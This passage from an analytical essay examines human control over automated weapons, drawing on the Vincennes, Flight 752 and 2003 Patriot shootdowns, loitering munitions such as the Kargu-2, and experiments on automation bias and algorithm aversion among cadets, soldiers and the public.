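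In Endsley's terms, the crew misperceived the altitude, misunderstood what the aircraft was and therefore expected an attack. The third error was a reasonable inference from the first two, though that does not settle whether anyone deserved blame. Rogers had formal control and used his judgement in deciding whether to fire. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had planned to fire, but he based his final decision on false reports.

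Some analysts cite the case as an example of "under-trust", in which people ignore correct information from a machine. But letting the machine decide would not necessarily have saved the airliner. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Crowe stressed that this remained a matter for human judgement. An automatic rule to fire on any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have destroyed the airliner.

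The design of the displays is a better target for criticism. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and the Navy later spent seven years on research that led to changes in the Aegis interface. Bode argues more generally that the more tasks designers give a system, the more likely its operators are to misread what it does. Better displays can reduce that risk, but on the *Vincennes* several consoles already showed the correct altitude, and nobody with influence over the decision looked at it in time.

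### Launching before there is a target

The *Vincennes* crew were deciding what to do about an aircraft that was already on their screens, but a soldier can launch a loitering munition before anyone has found the target. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 models. Those built to attack people or armoured vehicles can stay in the air for 15 minutes to 6 hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,850 square kilometres, roughly five times the area of Greater London. Operators normally direct the munition to a smaller area within that circle, but the attack may still happen up to 50 kilometres from the person who launched the weapon.

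This gap can improve control if a person still chooses the target. An ordinary missile commits its user at launch, whereas a loitering munition with a camera and a working radio link gives the operator time to look. Most manufacturers in the catalogue advertise their weapons this way, and most of the models let the operator call off the strike if, for example, a civilian walks into view. In this mode, six hours in the air gives the operator more chances to update their understanding of the situation.

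Bode and Watts point out that soldiers carry the smaller models in backpacks and use them near the front line, under stress and in danger, although the advertisements tend to show someone calm at a screen. At least eight of the 24 models also seem to have software that recognises targets or other objects, so the operator may be checking the software's suggestion instead of searching the picture with an open mind.

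If the munition chooses the target itself, the gap has the opposite effect, because control then depends on Endsley's third level, projection, and the projection has to hold for the whole flight. The radar-hunting Harpy, for example, has no camera. If the enemy switches the radar off, the munition breaks off its attack and resumes the search. When and where it strikes therefore depends partly on what the enemy's radar crew does.

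The operator of such a weapon also needs to know what will set it off. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that this has become harder to understand as target recognition has grown more complex. These weapons compare sensor readings with a "target profile", a pattern that represents the intended target. The profile is always an approximation, so functional understanding includes knowing what else might match it. Military radar is fairly distinctive, but many things could match a profile based on a heat signature or a pattern of movement.

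People are even harder to identify as lawful targets. A tank is unlikely to be in civilian use, but a fighter who surrenders becomes unlawful to attack without necessarily looking different to a sensor. Fourteen of the 24 models are meant for use against people, and manufacturers advertise 18 for populated areas. An operator could know exactly how the profile works and still be unable to predict whether a person who matches it will be a lawful target.

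Bode and Watts conclude that loitering munitions may make control over specific attacks "more nominal than meaningful". This conclusion is persuasive for weapons that choose their own targets but less certain for those that need an operator's approval. The catalogue relies on brochures, press reports and other public material, which contain little information about what operators see and do. Bode and Watts acknowledge this limit and ask governments to publish more, including how they train operators.

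### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The dispute over the Kargu-2 shows how hard it can be to establish basic facts. The drone weighs 7 kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes, up to 10 kilometres away. The UN panel's claim about its use in March 2020 takes up one paragraph of a report of more than 500 pages. According to that paragraph, users had programmed the weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

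The panel's paragraph was less definite than news reports that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. Bode and Watts note that the panel did not explicitly say which mode the Kargu-2 was in, or that its strikes killed anyone. The lack of a data link does not establish which mode it was in, because a drone can fly to coordinates entered by a person without one. The manufacturer, STM, advertised this ability in 2018. However, the panel described the weapons as having a "fire, forget and find" capability, which suggests that they searched for targets themselves.

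STM's denial left some room for doubt. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone's AI was mostly for navigation but also helped to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. After the UN report, the company stopped calling the Kargu-2 an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" and emphasised the operator's role.

Bode and Watts think the company changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself. The timing makes this plausible. If they are right, the Kargu-2 could probably attack by itself, but whether anyone used it that way in Libya remains unknown.

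According to a post published by the ICRC (2023), much of the public information on loitering munitions comes from a small group of sources, often linked to manufacturers, and it can serve commercial interests. Manufacturers have reason to stress autonomy when seeking buyers and human control when facing criticism. An army that buys such a drone also has to rely on such claims unless it runs its own tests, because its operators' functional understanding begins with what the seller tells them.

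### Systems that learn from data

Machine learning makes functional understanding harder even for the people who build a system. In older recognition software, an engineer specifies what to look for, such as a certain type of radar signal. A machine-learning program instead adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples in its training data. Engineers can read those numbers, but few correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. As Bode and Watts explain, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel calls this a "black box" problem, in which the operator can see what the system does but not why.

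In 2023 Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two of the 24 munitions they studied, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. AI has since spread in drones and in targeting software such as Maven. An AI system may work only in conditions that resemble its training data. One image classifier, for example, recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A system that keeps learning during a mission may also start to behave in ways nobody has tested.

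In 2026 critics of military AI concluded more broadly that the people overseeing these systems cannot know what the systems are "thinking", so a proposal that looks sensible might rest on grounds that the reviewer would reject. They are largely right that overseers cannot know this, but oversight is still possible because a reviewer can test a proposal against independent evidence without knowing how the software arrived at it. Captain Rogers could not know what his coordinator was thinking either, so he needed someone to read the altitude from a console.

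A reviewer who cannot inspect a system's reasons can still check its conclusion if there is independent evidence. A second camera, for example, might confirm that a vehicle is a missile launcher. But if software has identified a man as a fighter from his movements and contacts, the reviewer may have only the same data to check. In such cases, being unable to inspect the system's reasons is a serious problem.

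Testing can partly make up for an operator's limited understanding of how a system works internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for certifying systems before the military awards a contract, so that buyers know when a system will probably fail. An operator can use a warning such as "unreliable in snow" without knowing what causes the problem. But testers cannot try every situation, and an enemy will look for the ones they missed.

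Another proposal is to have the software explain its answers, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most affected them. Experiments on ordinary decisions, none involving weapons, have given mixed results. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

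Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and on hard mazes explanations made them less likely to follow wrong advice, probably because checking a marked route is much easier than solving the maze. An explanation that marks the supposed launch tube in an image could help someone reviewing targets in the same way, because the reviewer can look at that spot and see whether a launch tube is there.

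## Time, workload and the job of watching a machine

A reviewer who is able to check the software's proposal still needs time to do it and has to be paying attention when the proposal arrives. Some operators of automated weapons have too many decisions to make in too little time. Others watch a screen for hours while nothing happens and then have to act within a minute. Bode describes operators as either overloaded or underloaded, and the same person can be both in a single shift. Adding staff relieves an overloaded team but can make underload worse, because everyone has even less to do on a quiet night.

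### How much time each target gets

Suppose three people review targets that software has proposed, each for eight hours. Together they have 3 × 8 × 60 = 1,440 minutes. If they do nothing else, the time they have for each target depends on how many the software proposes.

| Proposed targets | Minutes per target | Minutes per check if two people must check each target |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 20 | 10 |
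| 300 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The figures are only an illustration, although 300 was also the low end of the daily target count in the 2026 Iran campaign, for which the US presumably had a much larger staff. In 20 minutes a reviewer can watch recent footage, read why the software proposed the target and ask a colleague about the buildings nearby, but 86 seconds is only enough to look at a picture and read a summary. Journalists have reported even shorter reviews of targets in Gaza.

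Real reviewers would have less time than this, because they take breaks, get tired and hand over to the next shift. They also don't have to divide their time evenly. If 30 of the 300 targets are difficult and need half an hour each, they take up 900 minutes, which leaves two minutes for each of the other 270. This is sensible as long as the reviewers can tell which targets are difficult, but if the software has labelled a school as a warehouse, the file may look easy.

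Targets may also arrive in bursts. At 300 per shift, a new one appears every 96 seconds on average. If 30 arrive within ten minutes, each of the three reviewers has one minute per target unless some reviews can be postponed. Reviewers can postpone a decision on a bridge, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away before they return to it.

Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) proposes a "time test", under which armed forces would set realistic standards for how long a legal assessment takes. Those standards could then be used to calculate how many reviewers are needed. If the minimum were ten minutes, three reviewers could handle 144 targets in a shift, and 1,000 targets would require 21 reviewers. A minimum would stop commanders from increasing the number of targets without adding reviewers, though it would not ensure that reviewers used the time well.

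### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops, in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected a counterattack, and the Revolutionary Guard had stationed mobile missile launchers around the capital and put them on the highest level of alert.

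After three days of official denials, the commander of the Guard's aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds" to decide whether to shoot. Bode and Watts also put the reaction time at about ten seconds, and add that the crew seemed to lack a clear understanding of the other traffic in Iranian airspace and that the operator had tried and failed to reach his superiors.

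Later investigations support much of this account but not the ten-second figure. The most detailed is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), by a team with access to classified intelligence. It takes the key times from Iran's reports, and the team found no reason to doubt them. The operator classified the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56 local time. He tried to report it to a coordination centre at 06:14:19, although the team could not confirm this. He fired at 06:14:39 and again at 06:15:09.

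The operator therefore had 43 seconds before the first launch. Hajizadeh's ten seconds might describe only part of that time, such as the end of the wait for an answer. Forty-three seconds is long enough to make a call, but it would have felt very short to someone who believed a cruise missile was coming. The launcher, a Russian-made Tor-M1, has a range of 12 to 16 kilometres, and a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 12 kilometres in 48 seconds.

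According to Iran, the operator's display was also off by 105 degrees because the crew had not aligned the launcher properly with north. The airliner was coming from the airport to the southeast but would have appeared to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Experts told the Canadian team that this error should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or climb, which could have distinguished an airliner from an incoming missile. The experts thought the operator might have fixated on targets in the sector he believed faced Iraq.

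The Tor-M1 cannot easily tell an airliner from a missile by itself, and its identification equipment may not have been able to communicate with civilian transponders. The operator therefore depended on the coordination centre. According to Janes, the centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes before he tried to call, so an answer to his call would probably have exposed the mistake.

Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had blocked the call. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought it more likely that the communications system could not carry all the traffic, or that the officers at the next level up could not process messages as fast as they came in. If the officers were overwhelmed, their workload left the operator to decide alone.

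The importance of the shortage of time depends on when the alignment error began. Iran said it began when the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 04:54, and that the launcher then stayed on standby until five minutes before the airliner took off. If so, nobody had much chance to notice the error. The Canadians found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert had been on standby for over an hour. They thought the launcher had probably been operating for about six hours, during which nine other flights left the airport. If those flights also appeared to come from the wrong direction, the operator's commanders had several chances to notice the error.

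Canada lost 55 citizens on the flight and was seeking reparations from Iran, so it was not a neutral investigator. But the Canadian team carefully marked in its report what it could not confirm, and Canada's safety board reached a similar view. In *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, Fox and Van Themsche (2021) call the Iranian explanation plausible but say Iran has provided no evidence for it. They also criticise Iran for saying what happened without explaining why.

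Some commentators blamed poor crew training, but the Canadian team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been a trainer on the Tor-M1. If so, his experience did not prevent the mistake. More time might not have helped either, unless it had brought him new information. He had another 30 seconds between the two launches, and he used them to see that the first missile had not destroyed the target and to fire again. Closing the airspace over Tehran would have kept the airliner off his screen.

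### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot also had about a minute to make decisions, but they spent most of the war watching for missiles that rarely came. Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object, and its software classifies it and displays it as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

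John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to mistake one kind of object for another, so at first the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

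This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts note that a report for a congressional committee later put the success rate below 9 per cent. Hawley says the Army was still very confident in the system after the war, and then cut its crews' training and experience.

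On 22 March 2003 Patriot's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, according to the British investigation that Bode and Watts cite, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The decision was made by a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

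By this account people decided to fire at the Tornado, so the case is a poor example of a machine acting alone. A better one is the loss of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. After the Tornado incident, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any launch, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare for a launch. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its seeker, found the F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

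The tactical director had formal control, since nothing could fire until the launchers were ready, but the order had an unintended effect. Hawley thinks the director either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the board judged with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

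US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. In a third friendly-fire incident, on 25 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US F-16, and the pilot attacked the radar, believing it was Iraqi.

A review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, helps explain how a system that seemed so reliable could do so badly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, so two mistaken engagements amount to roughly one in 20,000 flights, though many flights never came near a Patriot. But even a tiny error rate can matter when there are only nine real missiles. An operator who had seen thousands of correct labels had good reason to trust the next one, but much less reason when the label was "missile".

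The Army had been warned that the software misclassified objects. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of tests had revealed the problem. Developers did not fully fix it, and operators' training did not include the warnings. The electronic identification system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

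Training made these faults harder to catch. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had for 12 years trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

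### Why a monitor is badly placed to take over

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right time. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley replied, in effect, that nobody should expect people to do this reliably. Watching for a rare event is hard mental work, and it is very difficult to keep up when nothing unusual happens for hours. A long run without errors also makes people complacent, so they skip checks that would otherwise seem sensible. Experiments on over-reliance have measured this tendency more directly.

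When automation handles routine engagements, operators also get less practice and gradually lose the skill to handle any engagement. Yet they are most likely to have to step in for the hardest cases, the unusual or ambiguous ones that Hawley says software handles poorly. Hawley points to the same loss of skill among airline pilots who rely too much on automatic flight controls.

A person who takes over also has to work out what is going on. Someone who has been directing an air battle already knows which aircraft are nearby, where they came from and which have answered identification queries, but someone who has been monitoring may have to piece this together after the alarm. Hawley describes research showing that people in this position notice problems later and take longer to act. If they have only one minute, they may spend most of it catching up.

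Hawley argues that automation often increases the need for training, because the operator must understand both air defence and the software. Simulators help, but it is hard to prepare people for the extreme situations in which they will need to intervene. Crews who have only practised routines can become as "brittle" as the software, able to deal with expected situations but not strange ones.

Loss of skill and a poor understanding of the situation fit the two shootdowns better than a lapse of attention. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the supposed missile and queried it, and in the other shootdown the tactical director reacted to a false missile track. The two events therefore do not show that boredom itself caused the errors. Hawley's 2007 account also blames the operators less than the word "vigilance" suggests, and traces the failures to decisions that designers, trainers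 and commanders had made years earlier.

Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley admits, however, that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but very poor at predicting when or how often.

*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes accidents like these to how armed forces buy and develop software. It applies this explanation to the Patriot shootdowns, the *Vincennes* and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

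The two explanations overlap a good deal, since Hawley also complains that the Pentagon sets a system's requirements early and leaves most of the serious testing until it is too late to change the design. But the difference matters when deciding what to fix first. Better software would have given the Patriot crews fewer wrong labels, but no software will be free of errors, so they would still have needed better training to help them question the wrong labels that remained.

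Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. US policy requires "positive human control" over such systems, but he says that nobody has clearly defined the term, and that developers and users claim to meet the requirement even when it means little more than "a warm body" at the controls. After 35 years working with Patriot, he was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be.

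### Requiring permission from above

After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force, which directs Patriot units in operations, barred them from engaging any target without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

Under the rule, a second decision-maker could stop a launch based on a wrong label, but this took time. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. The request, decision and reply have to fit into the time left after allowing for the radar to detect the missile and the interceptor to reach it. Hawley says this is often impractical and that the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". Patriot units did not fire again during the invasion. No more ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown how many the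 slower procedure would have let through.

Asking for permission helps only if the officer giving it knows more than the crew. The Defense Science Board found that American air defence systems often failed to share and match their data. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes even its link to its own battalion headquarters was weak.

The operator who shot down Flight 752 was under a similar rule. According to Iran, he needed approval, got no answer and fired anyway. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict this and thought it very unlikely that anyone had authorised him to fire on his own. A permission rule therefore needs reliable communications, and crews need to know what to do when nobody answers. Telling them to hold fire protects friendly and civilian aircraft but may leave the crew and the people they are defending exposed to a real attack.

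The Army also accepted that Patriot is not always right, and began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the courses had not become much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In later tests, crews still made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

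### When waiting costs lives

Defenders of automatic fire can reply that a slow human decision also kills. A ballistic missile may hit before an operator can regain a clear understanding of what is in the air, and the deaths it causes matter as much as those of a friendly jet's crew. Patriot's record in 2003 gives some support to this argument. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces.

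Hawley accepts part of the argument. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary, because operators who try to approve each shot could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He also warns that people can trust a system too little and hold it back when it should act.

How sure a crew should be before firing depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a missile, *M* the number of people it would kill if nobody stopped it, and *F* the number who would die if the crew shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft. If we count only expected deaths and assume that the interceptor always hits, firing is better when

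*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*).

The MIT slides suggest that failing to fire could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. With *M* = 1,000 and *F* = 10, the crew should fire if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the object is a missile. But 1,000 deaths is close to a worst case, such as a chemical warhead hitting a crowded area. If the missile would kill ten people and the aircraft might be a two-seat jet, the threshold rises to 17 per cent. If the aircraft might instead be an airliner carrying 176 people, the threshold rises to 95 per cent.

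The argument for firing quickly is strongest when many missiles are coming and few other aircraft are around. Conditions in Iraq in 2003 were nearly the opposite, with nine missiles over 30 days and about 41,000 friendly flights. The Defense Science Board said an automatic protocol would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. The crew that shot down the Tornado were also responding to a supposed threat to their own radar, not to a missile heading for a city.

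Some precautions would reduce mistakes without delaying a shot at a real missile. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the electronic identification system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors. Commanders could also reserve the automatic mode for mass attacks and switch it off afterwards, provided that everyone who gives orders to the launchers knows which mode the launchers are in. If a missile leaves an operator no time to learn anything useful, requiring approval for each shot delays the defence without adding judgement.

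## Over-reliance on the machine's recommendation

An operator who has time to check a recommendation may still accept it without checking. This is called automation bias, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on a bus that software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert came. For example, a reviewer might never look for a clinic beside the target because the software had not marked one.

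Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours following it. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014), who studied why people prefer human forecasters to formulas that forecast better. Relying on a system counts as bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, so measuring either tendency requires knowing which recommendations were right.

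War on the Rocks (2026) describes a limit to the concept of automation bias. In classic automation bias, a commander can see several plausible targets but gives the recommended one too much weight. If the alternatives never appear on the screen, even an unbiased commander cannot choose them.

### Why people might defer

The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that it saves effort. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996 that people use automation as a "heuristic replacement" for seeking and weighing information themselves. Armed forces also buy these systems partly to save effort. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle technical detail while people concentrate on larger matters, such as complying with the law of war. But the technical details left to software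 can include errors such as a wrong coordinate or an out-of-date photograph.

A second explanation is misplaced authority, in which people credit a system with abilities its designers never gave it. A third is inattention. In a 2010 review that is still a standard reference, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people doing several tasks at once turn their attention away from the automated one. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the military example of a fighter pilot who also supervises armed drones. If a list of targets arrives quickly, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft on it.

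People may also defer to the machine because they feel less responsible or expect less blame. Modern War Institute points out that commanders who trust their own judgement and are wrong may look reckless, whereas those who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. A commander could then follow advice they privately doubt, and more time to think would not help.

In the experiment reported in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh enemy presence against the risk of collateral damage. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs. However, an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult situations, so they had not simply disengaged.

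### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy which trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries, including the United States.

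Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still in training, but the advice was actually right or wrong at random.

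The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

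The second row gives a share of all rounds analysed. The third covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. On both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the adjusted figures do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public).

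Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This is doubtful because the total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 analysed. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

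This could account for most of the figure. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, and the AI was right half the time, both would have been right in about 516 × 0.5 × 0.77 ≈ 200 of the 229 cases counted as aversion, leaving the cadets nothing to reject. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. Their study is good evidence about following wrong advice, but provides little evidence of how often people reject good advice.

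It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped, including its teaching on AI, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 72 per cent of them were men, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time AI tools were much more common. They also knew more about AI, but background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group a person belonged to.

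### A little knowledge

The public sample came from an earlier experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Military research on automation bias already existed, including Cummings's 2004 work with the Tomahawk interface, but most studies had used small American samples and many concerned aviation.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners tend to overestimate what they know. They gave each participant a score, *b*, for knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Their model for rounds with AI advice is

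log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

where the constant also absorbs the other characteristics they controlled for. The predicted chance of switching starts at 20 per cent for people with no background in AI, peaks at 25 per cent and falls to 16 per cent. The peak is at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. So the relation is not a straight line, and a short introduction to AI could make people rely on it more.

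The evidence for the fall is weaker than for the rise. The 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At that score the formula gives about 19 per cent, which is close to where the curve began. Few participants scored near the top. The average score was 0.23, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

The model also counts every change of answer as a switch, including changes from wrong to right, so switching is not the same as bias. Another result shows more directly how well people judged when to switch. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI used its advice well only about half the time, while those with the most did so nearly 70 per cent of the time.

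The curve does not clearly explain the cadets' results. They averaged 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of the score, which would put them almost exactly at the peak, where people should switch most. Kahn and colleagues place them past the peak, where reliance is falling, which fits the raw averages better because those peak at around 0.22. If the fitted curve is right, something other than background in AI protected the cadets from over-reliance.

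### Random advice in a simulated drone war

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much more deference in two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and the other with 423 people online. In each trial, participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

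The robot's opinions were random, yet when it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. They changed their decisions about firing roughly as often. A talking humanoid was only slightly more persuasive than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, with a reversal rate of 67.9 per cent compared with 65.1 per cent.

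In the aircraft task, people changed their answer in 23 per cent of all rounds with advice. That is far lower than the rates here, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice disagrees about half the time, so the rate after a disagreement was probably closer to 46 per cent. The remaining gap may be because the drone participants had to remember a symbol that had vanished, whereas people in the easier aircraft rounds could look at the wings again.

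Whether the drone participants were irrational is debatable. Suppose that a person is right with probability *h* and an adviser with probability *r*, that they make their errors independently, and that there are two equally likely answers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the adviser are

*r*(1 − *h*) : *h*(1 − *r*)

These odds favour the adviser whenever *r* is greater than *h*. The online participants rated the robot 3.78 out of 5 for ability at the task and themselves 2.85, so switching was sensible given their beliefs.

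The participants' mistake was to rate the robot so highly without grounds. It had told them that it was fallible, and they never learned whether it had been right in earlier trials. Holbrook and colleagues withheld this feedback to imitate decisions in which the truth is unknown at the time. Reviewers of real targets can be in a similar position if nobody finds out who was in the building.

Participants were less likely to defer to the machine when their first answer was "civilian" than when it was "enemy", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously. Still, they were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets.

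### Soldiers who trusted the machine less

The largest experiment with military personnel provides evidence against over-reliance. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference.

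In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) criticises legal scholars for repeatedly claiming, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp what a machine recommends. He says they have largely ignored research showing that people often avoid machines when the stakes are high. He also calls for caution about his own results because they come from one study.

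The criticism is fair, and the size and realism of the experiment make it hard to dismiss. But the experiment compared two sources of information, and a reviewer can trust software less than an intelligence officer and still trust it too much. The result shows that personnel did not favour the machine over people, but not how many of the machine's errors they would have caught. For the same reason, removing the difference in how they treated the two sources may not have improved their decisions, though the abstract reports that they evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully.

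A smaller study suggests that whether advice comes from a robot or a human may not matter much once people know their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then had to choose, hypothetically, between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, 48.8 per cent of those with a robot and 47.6 per cent of those with a human changed their answer.

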